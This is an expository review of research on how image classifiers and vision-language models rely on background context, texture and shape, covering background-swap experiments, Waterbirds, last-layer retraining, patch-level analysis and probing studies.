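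A model that has learned these associations may still use them badly. Vilas and colleagues also had both models choose an object's name from eight options, seven of them typical of other kinds of scene, so the background should have helped. InternVL's accuracy was 91% with the background and 76% without it, but LLaVA's was 62% with it and 71% without. Extra information can't lower the average accuracy of a system that combines evidence perfectly, so LLaVA's result is inconsistent with sound inference. It resembles the human result for isolated objects, and the likely reason is again that a plain background makes an object easier to pick out.

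### What more time gives a person

The people in these experiments had between 80 milliseconds and one second to look at each picture. Extra time doesn't seem to matter at the short end of that range, since human accuracy hardly changed when Zhang and colleagues varied the exposure from 50 to 200 milliseconds. CATNet, which examines a picture in repeated steps, also did no better with more steps.

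The benefit for people probably comes later, once they can move their eyes and look at the object again. Davenport reviews several studies in which people looked longer at an octopus in a drawing of a farm than at a tractor. This resembles the double take Quanta Magazine describes, but Davenport cautions that people may look longer because the octopus interests them or because they are trying to fit it into the scene, rather than because they have difficulty recognising it.

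People can usually name an unusual object in a familiar scene if they have enough time. Rosenfeld and colleagues relied on earlier work that found this, and researchers tested it again in 2026 by asking people to list the objects in unusual scenes. Li and colleagues also checked 300 of their questions about misleading scenes by hand and found problems with only 2%, so the objects were generally visible to someone who looked for them. The detector that failed on the elephant in the living room had the whole photograph, with no time limit and no scrambled picture to interrupt it, but it made only a single pass before answering. Its failure is more like the error a person makes after seeing a picture for 80 milliseconds than like anything a person would do with time to study the photograph.

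Even that comparison fails for the other objects in the scene. Biederman and colleagues tested whether a sofa floating in a street would make people miss an ordinary fire hydrant on the pavement, and found no effect on misses or false alarms. Context lowered people's accuracy in a brief glance only for the object that didn't belong. In the elephant experiment, adding an object disrupted the detection of others even when it covered none of them.

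People were also quick to notice that something was wrong. In a second experiment, Biederman and colleagues told 48 students which object to judge and where it would appear, then showed the scene for 150 milliseconds. The students detected 88% of the violations and wrongly reported a violation in about 10% of normal cases. A person who notices that a scene is odd has a reason to look again and to rely less on what such scenes usually contain. An ordinary detector outputs boxes, labels and confidences, and has no separate output for an object that doesn't belong.

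The claim that networks do what people do therefore holds for little more than the general direction of the effect when people see an image briefly. Even a closer match wouldn't show that the networks' reliance on context is sound, since people's reliance may be unsound too. To test whether it is sound, researchers have to compare the weight a network gives to context with the weight the odds justify. Hermann and colleagues made that comparison for birds on land and water and found that their networks gave the background too much weight.

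## How much of recognition rests on the object and how much on the background

The three explanations make different predictions about how much the label depends on the object's own pixels. If classifiers rely on shortcuts, changing the background should often change the label even when the object is clear. If they are making sound inferences, this should happen only when the object is hard to make out. If the background interferes with recognition, any busy background should make recognition somewhat worse. Researchers have tested these predictions mainly with ImageNet classifiers and photographs, most of which show one main object. The networks had already learned every class in these tests, so the tests put familiar kinds of objects in unusual settings.

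### Nine classes with exchanged backgrounds

*Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) reports measurements that later studies build on. It uses nine broad classes: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. A program cut the object out of each photograph and pasted it onto a background from another. For pictures of the background alone, the researchers deleted the rectangle around the object and filled the gap with black in one version and with strips copied from the rest of the scene in another.

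Networks trained only on pictures without the object correctly classified 40 to 50% of ordinary photographs, where guessing would give 11%. Backgrounds therefore contain a lot of information about the label. These networks could not learn from the object, so the table below shows how much of this information a network uses when it can. It lists the accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used network, after three kinds of training. The larger nine-class set has four times as many pictures as the smaller one.

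| What the network received | Trained on the small nine-class set | Trained on the larger nine-class set | Trained on all of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 86.0% | 96.3% | 96.2% |
| Object on another background from its own class | 73.8% | 89.9% | 82.3% |
| Object on black | 63.2% | 84.1% | – |
| Object on a background from a random class | 53.6% | 75.6% | 76.3% |
| Background alone, gap filled with strips | 40.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |

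Xiao and colleagues measured reliance on the background as the difference between the second and fourth rows. The difference was 6.0 points for ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet. It ranged from 6 to 14 points across the five ImageNet-trained networks they tested, and from 13 to 22 across five networks trained on the larger nine-class set. The background can both help and mislead: in the middle column, a matching background added about 6 points compared with plain black, and a random one took away about 8.

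The two networks on the right did almost equally well with random backgrounds, and the one trained on nine classes was ahead only when the background matched. Xiao and colleagues tried to find out why ImageNet training makes networks less dependent on the background, but didn't succeed. Training with 144 narrow classes instead of nine broad ones reduced the difference in accuracy between matching and random backgrounds by only 2.3 points, and adding more pictures hardly changed it.

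The 6 to 14 points may underestimate the background's effect, because a "matching" background often came from a photo of a different species. The reptile class covers 36 ImageNet classes, so a turtle could be pasted where a snake had been. Some of the drop between the first two rows could therefore also come from the background, although flaws in the cutting and pasting must account for part of it.

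In the worst case, where the researchers chose the most misleading background for each object, a network answered with the background's class for 87.5% of the objects. A few backgrounds caused many of these errors. The most effective insect background made the network answer "insect" for 52% of objects that weren't insects, but most insect backgrounds did so far less often.

The effect of such backgrounds could have been specific to the one network. To test this, *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026) divided 40 ImageNet classifiers into two halves of similar accuracy, used one half to select a pairing of objects and backgrounds, and tested that pairing on the other half. It found that a pairing that is hard for some classifiers is also hard for others, which suggests that they have learned similar associations.

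The other result is that the network classified about 35% of images correctly in the original photograph but incorrectly when the same object appeared on a random background. This figure is for the network in the first column of the table, which had the least training data. It includes errors caused by pasting as well as errors caused by losing the original background. That network's accuracy fell by 32 percentage points between the original photographs and the random backgrounds, and 12 of those points were lost even when the new background came from the right class.

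### Backgrounds at graded distances

In that design, a background either comes from the right class or doesn't. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, instead placed objects on backgrounds that ranged from fitting to very unfitting. They removed the main object from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, filled the gap with plausible scenery, and pasted cut-out objects from 918 classes at random positions onto 260 of these backgrounds. This gave 953,862 test pictures. The 35 networks they tested chose among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time.

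When the object appeared alone on a black, white or random-noise background, accuracy was 12 to 16 points lower than on the original photographs. When only the background was shown, six representative networks averaged 13.3% accuracy. About a quarter of their wrong answers were among the 25 classes most similar to the missing object's class, compared with 2.9% when the researchers shuffled the labels. Some of the other wrong answers, such as "seashore", described what was visible.

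People in Davenport and Potter's experiment did best when the object was on plain white, but these networks did worse without a scene. The comparison isn't exact, because people saw pasted objects in every condition, while the networks' baseline was the unedited photograph. Still, if backgrounds mainly interfered with recognition, removing them should have helped the networks.

When the researchers placed objects on the backgrounds, accuracy fell steadily as the distance between object and background grew. It was on average 14.5 points lower for the farthest pairings than for the nearest, with drops of 9 to 19 points depending on the network. Older convolutional networks, transformers and CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, all showed the decline.

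The effect of distance on accuracy varied with the kind of scene. Bersch and colleagues calculated it for each of the 260 backgrounds and found that accuracy tended to fall with distance for 184 of them and rise for the other 76. Most of the steep declines occurred in nature scenes, while rises were more common in human settings such as roads, tables and the insides of houses. In these settings, an out-of-place object was sometimes easier to recognise than one that belonged there.

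This makes the famous elephant in the living room a less typical example than it might seem. On this measure, indoor scenes are among those where an unfitting object more often did better. Bersch and colleagues suggest that nature scenes create stronger expectations because the things people keep in houses vary so much, but they didn't test this. Another possible reason is interference, since a chair in a dining room is surrounded by things with similar legs, edges and fabrics, while an elephant there has few look-alikes.

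### How the distance was defined and whether it is circular

The distances come from the classifiers themselves. Bersch and colleagues treated two classes as close if the lists of weights that a classifier uses to score them pointed in a similar direction:

distance between classes i and j = 1 − (uᵢ · uⱼ) / (|uᵢ| × |uⱼ|)

Here uᵢ is the vector of weights for class i, uᵢ · uⱼ is the sum of the products of matching weights, and |uᵢ| is the vector's length. Suppose there are only three features: dry grass, wrinkled hide and cushions. If the weights are (1, 2, 0) for "elephant", (2, 1, 0) for "rhinoceros" and (0, −1, 2) for "couch", every vector has length √5. The distance from elephant to rhinoceros is 1 − 4/5 = 0.2, and the distance from elephant to couch is 1 + 2/5 = 1.4.

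The researchers calculated these distances for ten classifiers, put them on a common scale and averaged them. For each background, they ranked all the classes by their distance from the class of the removed object. If that object was a couch, for example, an elephant would rank as far away.

One reason to suspect that this is circular is that eight of the ten classifiers were also among the 35 networks tested, so the decline might reflect only how those eight separate classes. But Bersch and colleagues found that accuracy also fell for the other networks. It fell by 15.4 points for those eight, by 17.2 for six other networks from the same families, and by 13.3 for 21 networks from other families.

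The second reason is harder to dismiss. In the example above, elephants and rhinoceroses are close partly because the classifier gives weight to grass for both classes. If classifiers rely on backgrounds, the distances between their classes will partly measure how similar the backgrounds are. The result could then mean only that backgrounds mislead a network most when they differ most from those it associates with the object.

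To test how much the result depended on ordinary classifiers, the researchers took three networks that had learned their features without labels and trained only a new final layer on ImageNet's labels. When they combined the distances from those layers, accuracy fell by an average of 12.0 points as distance increased. But the decline disappeared with other measures of similarity. When they compared the pictures in two classes directly, accuracy first fell with distance and then recovered, ending about 2 points higher than it started. Distances in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, also produced a U-shaped curve.

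The study shows that the same object becomes harder to recognise as its background suggests a class that classifiers separate more sharply from the correct one. It doesn't show that scenes people would find stranger are harder, because nobody has checked whether people would rank the pairings in the same way. The result supports the idea that networks treat the background as evidence, but doesn't show whether they give that evidence the right weight.

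### Separating the background from the pasting

Unnatural edges may have caused the errors in the elephant experiment, so both studies had to account for them. Xiao and colleagues pasted objects onto both matching and random backgrounds. Rough edges occur in both cases, so their effect should largely cancel when one accuracy is subtracted from the other. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) uses these same pictures and compares only pairs in which the same object has the same size and position.

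Bersch and colleagues relied on a similar argument. Bad edges can lower accuracy at every distance, but they can make accuracy decline with distance only if they get worse as distance increases. The researchers checked 18 properties of the pasted objects, including size, position and the complexity of the outline, and found almost no relation to distance; the strongest correlation was 0.027. They then used regression to adjust for position, size, and the difficulty of each background and cut-out. This reduced the average decline from 14.46 to 9.93 points, but all 35 networks still did worse at greater distances. Further adjusting for abrupt changes of brightness and colour at the object's edge made practically no difference.

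These controls can't remove flaws specific to one pairing of object and background. A fish photographed under water has the wrong light for a meadow, and such lighting mismatches tend to be worse when the object and background are less related in meaning. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* adds a stricter check for the effects of compositing itself, excluding any classifier whose number of correct answers on 800 check images differs by more than 8 from its number on the 800 originals.

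Removing an object from a picture can leave clues about it. A black rectangle shows the object's approximate size and proportions, which hint at its class. A network that Xiao and colleagues had trained only on objects against black still got about 23% of the background-only pictures right. Blacking out the object's exact outline reveals even more. *Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?* (2026), a study of networks that tell individual jaguars apart, points out that a jaguar-shaped hole still shows the animal's pose, and uses an image generator to fill the hole with scenery.

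Xiao and colleagues had avoided such generators because one that had learned where insects live might paint an insect into the gap on a flower. Bersch and colleagues used a generator but inspected every result by eye. Leftover objects therefore probably didn't affect their 13.3% for backgrounds alone, though a person could miss a faint trace that a network would detect.

Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, avoided pasting altogether. They left each photograph intact and added random noise either to the object or to everything around it. Their measure compares the two effects:

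relative foreground sensitivity = (b − f) / (2 × min(m, 1 − m))

Here b is the accuracy with a noisy background, f is the accuracy with a noisy object, and m is the average of the two. If a network scores 80% with a noisy background and 60% with a noisy object, its sensitivity is 0.2 / 0.6 = 0.33. Sensitivity ranges from −1 to 1, and positive values mean that noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the background does.

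On average, the networks were more sensitive to noise on the object than to noise in the background. But the results varied greatly between classes, and for ships and birds, background noise often did more harm. Both usually appear against large areas of water or sky, so the networks may have used the background as a shortcut. Noise can also interfere with recognition, as it seems to have done when YOLOv3 called a cat a dog. The noise test therefore measures how much the background affects recognition, but doesn't show whether the cause is a shortcut or interference.

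### The leopard-print sofa

Even a network that relies on the object may not recognise it the way a person does. A few years before the elephant experiment, a standard ImageNet classifier labelled a picture of a leopard-print sofa as a big cat. The spots were on the sofa, so the background can't explain the mistake. The classifier seems to have relied on the surface pattern and ignored the outline.

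Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, using a program that repaints a picture in the style of a different one. ResNet-50 labelled a cat with elephant skin as an Indian elephant, with a confidence of 0.64. The researchers showed 1,280 such pictures to people and to four networks. Among answers that named either the shape or the texture, people named the shape 95.9% of the time and ResNet-50 named it 22.1% of the time. The same kind of network named the shape 81% of the time after training on pictures repainted in the style of random paintings, where texture no longer helped identify the object. The preference for texture must therefore have come largely from the training pictures.

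Some networks can examine only small squares of a picture and cannot use how the squares are arranged. With squares of 33 by 33 pixels, such a network had the right label among its top five answers for 86.4% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. A square that size might contain an eye or some fur, but not the outline of an animal, so a network can do well on ImageNet without learning what whole objects look like.

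*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) identifies several problems with the experiment that used the repainted pictures. The texture often included colours and parts of the other object's shape. It also covered the background as well as the object, so it occupied much more of the picture than the shape did. People answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines, which may have encouraged them to choose the shape. A network's preference between two conflicting clues also doesn't show how well it would manage without one of them.

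Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened one kind of information at a time. They smoothed away texture, removed colour, or cut the picture into tiles and shuffled them. Shuffling nine large tiles disrupts the overall outline, and shuffling 36 smaller ones also breaks up local shapes such as ears and wheels. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and networks kept.

| What the researchers weakened | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training | CLIP |
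|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | 97.9% | 79.5% | 86.7% | 94.9% |
| Overall outline | 96.5% | 83.2% | 94.3% | 95.9% |
| Local shape | 76.3% | 27.6% | 61.8% | 75.8% |
| Colour | 99.9% | 92.4% | 94.8% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet-50 did far worse without local shapes than without texture, and CLIP's results were close to people's. Burgert and colleagues concluded that such networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture.

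By their own measures, smoothing left about half of the texture, while shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape, so the two rows don't compare equal losses. Shuffling also adds a grid of false edges. When they drew only the edges of 64 tiles over an intact picture, the basic ResNet-50 kept 54% of its accuracy. Shuffling the tiles reduced that to 7%, so the false edges account for a good part of the harm but not all of it.

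Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticised both experiments and built a cleaner set of pictures that show either a shape or a texture. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means no preference, ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49 on their pictures, compared with 0.77 on the older ones. CLIP-type networks and DINOv2 preferred shape. The new set was balanced, with ten classes chosen for their distinctive shapes, such as hourglasses, and ten for their distinctive textures, such as strawberries, so the 0.49 might not hold for ImageNet as a whole.

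The disagreement is partly about words. A leopard's spots form small rings, which count as texture because they repeat and as local shape because each has a contour. Shuffling 36 tiles of an image would leave many of the rings whole. Burgert and colleagues found that zebras were among the classes that depended unusually little on local shape in their test, and leopards may well be similar. In the sofa's case, then, one distinctive pattern is enough for a network to name a class. Networks need more than that for most classes, but older ones in particular could often recognize objects from small pieces, using little information about how the pieces fit together.

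A network that identifies objects from small patches of an image is especially prone to interference from the background, because a patch of grey hide and a patch of cushion count as evidence in much the same way.

### Whether the networks learned only the background

The ordinarily trained networks in these studies all used the object to some extent, so it is false to say that image classifiers in general learn only the background. A network that had learned only the background would do no better than chance with an object on a black background, and changing the object would never change its answer. The nine-class ResNet-50 got 84% right on black backgrounds, and the ImageNet-trained one got 76% right on random backgrounds but only 18% with no object. In Bersch and colleagues' test, removing the scene lowered accuracy by 12 to 16 points, while removing the object lowered it to 13.3%.

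The background matters more for some pictures and classes, such as many photographs of ships and birds. It also seems to have influenced the networks more than sound inference would justify. Context can reasonably help to choose between two similar breeds of dog, and many of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are that similar. But Xiao and colleagues tested classes as different as fish and insects, and most of the objects were clear enough for the networks to recognise on a matching background. Random backgrounds still lowered the ImageNet-trained networks' accuracy by 6 to 14 percentage points, and training on random backgrounds nearly eliminates this loss.

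These figures are averages over classifiers and many classes, so they don't show how much the 2018 detector relied on grass when it recognised elephants, which nobody measured. A wrong label also doesn't show that the object's features were missing, since Bersch and colleagues found that some transformers still registered the object in pictures they mislabelled.

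## Whether a network that misnames an object still holds evidence of it

A network may label a cow on sand "camel" because it has no feature that responds to cows, or because it has one that responds normally but has too little influence on the label. The cow classifier in the earlier worked example makes the second kind of error because its background weight is three times its animal weight.

A network can misname an object because it has no feature for that object, or because it has the feature but weights it poorly. The wrong label doesn't reveal which is the case. Fixing the first problem requires learning the feature from pictures, while the second only requires changing the weights given to the existing feature.

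### Training a new classifier on old features

Researchers tell the two cases apart with two closely related tests, one of which is probing. They run labelled pictures through a trained network, record the numbers at one layer, and train a small separate classifier, called a probe, to predict from those numbers whether, for example, a picture contains a cow. If the probe does well on new pictures, that layer carries information about cows. The probe is usually linear, meaning that it computes a weighted sum, as a network's final layer does. A more powerful probe could learn to recognize cows even from numbers that barely distinguish them.

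The other test is last-layer retraining. Researchers discard the final layer and train a new one on images whose backgrounds don't predict the label. The earlier layers stay fixed, so any improvement must come from weighting the same features differently.

Suppose we reset the cow classifier's weights to 0 and retrain it on equal numbers of cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. Each cow on grass raises the background weight by as much as a cow on sand lowers it, and the camels cancel out in the same way, so the background weight stays at 0. The animal weight grows because the animal input agrees with the label in every picture, and the classifier now labels cows on sand correctly. Without an animal input, it would be no more accurate than chance after retraining on these pictures.

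### Birds on the wrong background

Most of this research uses Waterbirds, a dataset Sagawa and colleagues made in 2019 by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto scenes of land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The background matches the type of bird in 95% of the 4,795 training pictures. The other 240 consist of 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. All the pictures are composites, so pasting alone can't explain why networks do worse on mismatched pictures.

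Researchers usually report worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background. Average accuracy would hide the failure, because a network that used only the background would still be right 95% of the time on pictures like those in the training set.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds in the ordinary way. Its average accuracy was 98.1%, but its worst-group accuracy was 74.9%. They then trained a new last layer on separate pictures, using every picture from the smallest group and an equal number from each of the others. A penalty pushed the weights of unhelpful features towards zero. Because the balanced set was small, they repeated this with ten random selections and averaged the weights. Worst-group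 accuracy rose to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell to 94.2%, presumably because the network relied less on the background, which helps in ordinary pictures.

They also made versions of the collection that varied how often the background matched the bird, and tested the networks on birds against plain grey. These networks kept their original last layers.

| Training pictures | Worst-group accuracy on land and water | Worst-group accuracy on grey |
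|---|---|---|
| Background agrees with bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background agrees with bird in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background agrees with bird in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row had never trained on a bird with the wrong background, and it misclassified most of the pictures in its worst group. But on grey backgrounds it did about as well as the network trained on balanced backgrounds. It could still recognise the birds, but a misleading background had more influence on the classification. The scores also behaved much like the cow classifier's. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a picture's class scores were close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone.

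The last row is harder to explain as a shortcut, because that network saw only grey backgrounds during its Waterbirds training and couldn't have learned there that water predicts waterbirds. Yet its worst-group accuracy on land and water was about as low as that of the network trained with 95% agreement. It may have kept associations from ImageNet, or the unfamiliar scenery may have interfered with the birds' features.

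*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) tested whether training a network specifically to avoid the shortcut gives it better features. The method examined, which concentrates on the group with the highest loss, reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.6%, compared with 68.8% for ordinary training. After last-layer retraining, however, the ordinary network reached 91.1% and the specially trained one 90.0%. The special training had therefore mostly improved the last layer's weights, and the two networks' features were about equally good.

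A network can become much more accurate on birds in unusual settings while still giving the background some weight. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) reports that retraining the last layer raised accuracy on waterbirds over land from 72.86% to 92.55%, but questions whether this removes every unwanted feature from the network's predictions.

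### How much the retraining pictures and earlier training contribute

Last-layer retraining depends on the mix of pictures used for it. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) varied the balance of both the training set and the retraining set, from one exception for every twenty ordinary pictures to equal numbers, while keeping the amount of data at each stage constant. Retraining clearly helped only when its pictures were better balanced than the training set, and it tended to do harm when they were worse balanced.

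Some earlier methods seemed to work without balanced pictures. Hill and colleagues argue that these methods restored the balance indirectly, for example by giving more weight to pictures the network had got wrong. A network's features may therefore contain good evidence of an elephant in a living room, but retraining still requires some pictures in which elephants or their usual surroundings appear without the other.

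Training on Waterbirds may also add little to the network's bird features. Izmailov and colleagues fitted a new last layer to a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet, using balanced Waterbirds pictures, and obtained a worst-group accuracy of 88.2%. Training the whole network on Waterbirds before fitting the last layer raised this only to 92.9%. The two figures were 94.0% and 94.3% for a larger network pretrained on a bigger version of ImageNet, whose classes include many of the Waterbirds species.

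Waterbirds is therefore good evidence that training with a strong shortcut doesn't erase bird features a network already has, but much weaker evidence that a network would learn those features while the shortcut was available. Izmailov and colleagues advise against using Waterbirds as the main measure of feature learning, especially for networks already trained on large datasets. In their experiments, training on datasets of celebrity faces, satellite images and chest X-rays improved the features more consistently than training on Waterbirds did.

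### Patches that name the object

Retraining the last layer shows whether the features of whole pictures can separate the classes, but not where in a misnamed picture the evidence is. Bersch and colleagues investigated where it is in ViT-B/16, a transformer that divides a picture into 196 patches. They used 75,000 of their pictures of objects pasted onto backgrounds that suited the objects to varying degrees.

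ViT-B/16 keeps a list of numbers for each patch and one extra list, a summary that gathers information from the patches through attention. The network updates all the lists in twelve stages, called blocks, and then computes the class scores from the summary alone. To find the highest-scoring class for each patch, the researchers applied the final layer's weights to that patch's numbers. This method, called the logit lens, needs no new training, but the network was never trained to label single patches.

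They counted an object as found if at least 20 patches were assigned exactly the right class. They called a case "found-but-lost" when the object met this threshold but the network still gave the wrong label.

| Outcome | Share of pictures | Average number of patches naming the right class | Right class among the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 57.2% | about 142 in the clearest cases | always |
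| Wrong label, at least 20 patches right | 14.1% | about 54 | 98.7% |
| Wrong label, fewer than 20 patches right | 28.7% | about 3.5 | 37% |

About a third of the errors were found-but-lost cases, in which the patches and the summary both moved towards the right class until the second-last block. In the last block, the patches kept moving towards it, but the summary moved away. The summary's average closeness to the right class fell from about 0.48 to 0.23, on a scale where 1 means that the summary's top class is the right one. The right class typically ended up ranked second.

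The 54 patches are not independent pieces of evidence. The pasted objects cover about a tenth of the picture on average, or roughly 20 patches, but in the clearest correct cases about 142 patches yield the object's label. Attention must have carried information about the object into patches that show only scenery. In found-but-lost cases, this spread seems to stop partway.

Bersch and colleagues used this pattern to write a rule for correcting some of the errors without knowing the right answer. The rule swaps the top class and the runner-up when three conditions hold:

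- Their scores differ by less than 1, so the network's confidence in the top class is less than about 2.7 times its confidence in the runner-up.
- In the second-last block, the patches that name the runner-up are more tightly clustered than those that name the top class. Their average distance from the centre of their cluster must be smaller by more than one patch width.
- The two classes are far enough apart on the researchers' measure of distance between classes, which prevents swaps between similar breeds.

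The rule corrected 4,277 found-but-lost errors and 428 others, but changed 456 correct labels to incorrect ones. The net gain was (4,277 + 428 − 456) / 75,000, or 5.7 percentage points.

This figure is probably optimistic, because the researchers chose the thresholds using the same 75,000 pictures. When they applied the rule unchanged to four other transformers, it gained only 0.9 to 1.9 points. On the smallest of these, it made more correct labels wrong than it fixed found-but-lost errors, and the net gain came from other corrections. The rule also suits this collection well, since the right answer is always a single pasted object and the competing class often comes from the scenery. In an ordinary photograph, a small cluster of patches could just as easily correspond to something unimportant. Bersch and colleagues present the rule as a diagnostic test, not a practical remedy.

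One of the four other transformers has no summary and averages the patches instead. It still had found-but-lost errors in 14.9% of pictures, so a separate summary can't be the only cause of these errors. Averaging can also lose an object if only a few patches strongly support it and many others support something else.

Most of the drop in accuracy on less fitting backgrounds came from cases in the last row of the table, where few patches named the object. The share of found-but-lost cases changed much less. Outweighed evidence therefore explains some of the errors, but not most of the drop.

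The last row may include objects that the network partly recognised. A patch counted only if its top label, out of 1,000 classes, was exactly right, so a closely related breed counted as a miss. The right class was among the top five in 37% of these cases, far more often than chance. A trained probe might find evidence that the final layer's weights miss. Bersch and colleagues didn't alter the patches or the summary to see whether the label changed, so they haven't established what moves the summary away from the right class.

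### When the object's features are missing

Shah and colleagues' pictures, which show a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or truck, allow a harder test than Waterbirds. Their networks used only the digit, but some features might still have distinguished cars from trucks. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on similar pictures to find out.

The researchers trained a new classifier on the network's features, using balanced pictures. When 1% or 5% of the original training pictures had been exceptions, this classifier was almost as accurate as a network trained and tested without the digits. Blanking out the digit would not have been a fair test, because the network could still have answered from the top half. A 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0, so a black top half looks more like a 1.

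When there were no exceptions, the result depended on how hard the lower half was to learn. The features still separated coats from dresses, or 7s from 9s, with high accuracy, but they separated cars from trucks much less accurately. In that case, the lack of exceptions and the large difference in difficulty together left the network with poor features for the object.

This agrees with the theory that a nearly perfect shortcut can suppress other features. LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that last-layer retraining depends on the network having learned both the shortcut and the true feature, and that this assumption still lacks a theoretical justification. The experiment with coloured borders doesn't show whether the network still held evidence of the objects, because Truong and Truong measured its answers and did not test whether a new classifier could recover the objects from its features.

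Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, trained a smaller network on Waterbirds without first training it on ImageNet. Retraining the last layer raised its accuracy on birds with the wrong background only from 67.4% to 73.3%. Methods that corrected the imbalance while training the whole network reached only 75.0% to 76.7%. Most of the shortfall therefore probably has a cause other than the background shortcut, such as too few pictures from which to learn what the birds look like.

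Retraining can also be difficult because the network combines good features with bad ones before they reach the last layer. Many image networks end with global average pooling, which replaces each feature's grid of responses with their average. Suppose a feature responds at 1.0 in the 5 grid cells that contain a duck and at 0.1 in the other 44. The average is (5 × 1.0 + 44 × 0.1) / 49, or about 0.19. A picture of rippling water with no duck gives almost the same average if the feature responds at 0.19 in every cell. The last layer receives only the average, so it can't use this feature to tell the two pictures apart, even though their grids are clearly different.

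A real network has hundreds of features, and a suitable combination of their averages may still reveal the duck. To see how much the mixing matters, Chew and Wang used pictures with a digit in one half and a photograph in the other. They replaced each half in turn with the same half of another picture and measured the change in the network's output:

share due to the photograph = change from replacing the photograph / (change from replacing the photograph + change from replacing the digit)

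| Network | Share due to the photograph |
|---|---|
| Trained where the digit didn't predict the label | 95.6% |
| Trained where the digit usually predicted the label | 69.9% |
| The same, with a retrained last layer | 81.6% |
| The same, with a retrained last layer and a learned weighted average | 95.2% |

At single positions in the grid, most responses depended almost entirely on one half of the picture. After averaging, many features depended on both halves. Replacing the plain average with a weighted one, which learned from balanced pictures which positions to emphasise, nearly restored the performance of the network that had no shortcut to learn. The evidence was present and separable until averaging mixed it, so this mixing is a measurable form of the feature interference that Rosenfeld and colleagues proposed.

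The weighted average helped less with birds, raising accuracy on mismatched pictures in Waterbirds from 73.3% to 74.6%. It can give some positions more weight than others, but it can't add bird features that the earlier layers never learned.

Retraining the last layer can also leave an old preference largely in place. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a ResNet-50 on the repainted ImageNet pictures, the share of conflicts in which it chose shape over texture rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. A network trained entirely on such pictures chose shape in 81% of conflicts, so most of the difference in this case depended on the earlier layers.

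### What a probe finds in pictures of objects with missing parts

A vision language model can make the opposite mistake from the detector in the elephant experiment, by reporting something expected that isn't there. In *MissingBench-Verified*, Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) edited 452 photographs to remove one essential part of an object, such as the spout of a kettle or the handlebar of a bicycle. They then asked nine models whether the part was visible. The models correctly reported it missing in 40% to 70% of the edited photographs, while people did so in 98%. On the original photographs, the models were right 94% to 100% of the time.

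The researchers examined a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, more closely. It reported the missing part as not visible in only 29.4% of the edited pictures. They recorded its hidden states, the lists of numbers at each layer just before it began to answer, and trained linear probes on these states to tell edited pictures from originals. They kept all versions of a photograph on the same side of the split between training and test data, so that recognizing the scene wouldn't help a probe.

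The measure of success was the chance that a randomly chosen edited picture gets a higher "edited" score than a randomly chosen original. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. From the second layer onwards, probes on the hidden state scored between 0.89 and 0.94. When the model had to answer without writing out its reasoning, the probability it gave to "not visible" scored 0.82, so the hidden state separated the pictures better than the model's answer did.

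The probes may have detected the editing rather than the missing spout. They learned to separate edited pictures from originals, and a generative image editor had redrawn 64% of the edited pictures, which may have left faint traces throughout. When Luo and colleagues trained probes on the parts of the model's input that correspond to regions of the picture, probes on a region far from the missing part scored 0.734 and probes on the region of the part itself scored 0.727. The results therefore don't establish that the model encoded the spout's absence but answered according to what kettles usually look like. Pictures with equally extensive edits that leave every part in place would be a better comparison.

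Even if a probe clearly detected the missing part, that wouldn't prove that the model uses this information. Suppose the cow classifier had a fifth input that recorded the time of day, with a weight of 0. A probe could read the time perfectly from the classifier's inputs, but changing the time would never change a label. Conversely, a linear probe can miss information that later layers can extract with more complicated calculations.

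To test whether a model uses the evidence in its hidden state, researchers have to change that state and see whether the answer changes. Luo and colleagues did this by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a direction, to the state. One direction was the difference between the average states for edited and original pictures. When the model reasoned before answering, adding this direction at layer 27 of 36 raised the share of edited pictures in which it correctly reported a missing part from 27.9% to 65.2%. However, the share of original pictures in which it wrongly reported a missing part also rose, from 2.8% to 21.8%. The average of its accuracy on edited pictures and its accuracy on original pictures rose from 62.6% to 71.7%.

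The change shows that this direction can influence the answer. But the model had output "not visible" too rarely, and the researchers added the same numbers for every picture. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from making that output more frequent, rather than from better use of the evidence in each picture.

Adding the direction that the probe had learned gave a different result. At layer 18, it changed many of the model's immediate answers. At layer 27, it hardly affected them and left the reasoned answers unchanged, even though a probe at that layer could separate edited pictures from originals with a score of 0.92. Later layers evidently made little use of the direction that best separated the pictures for the probe.

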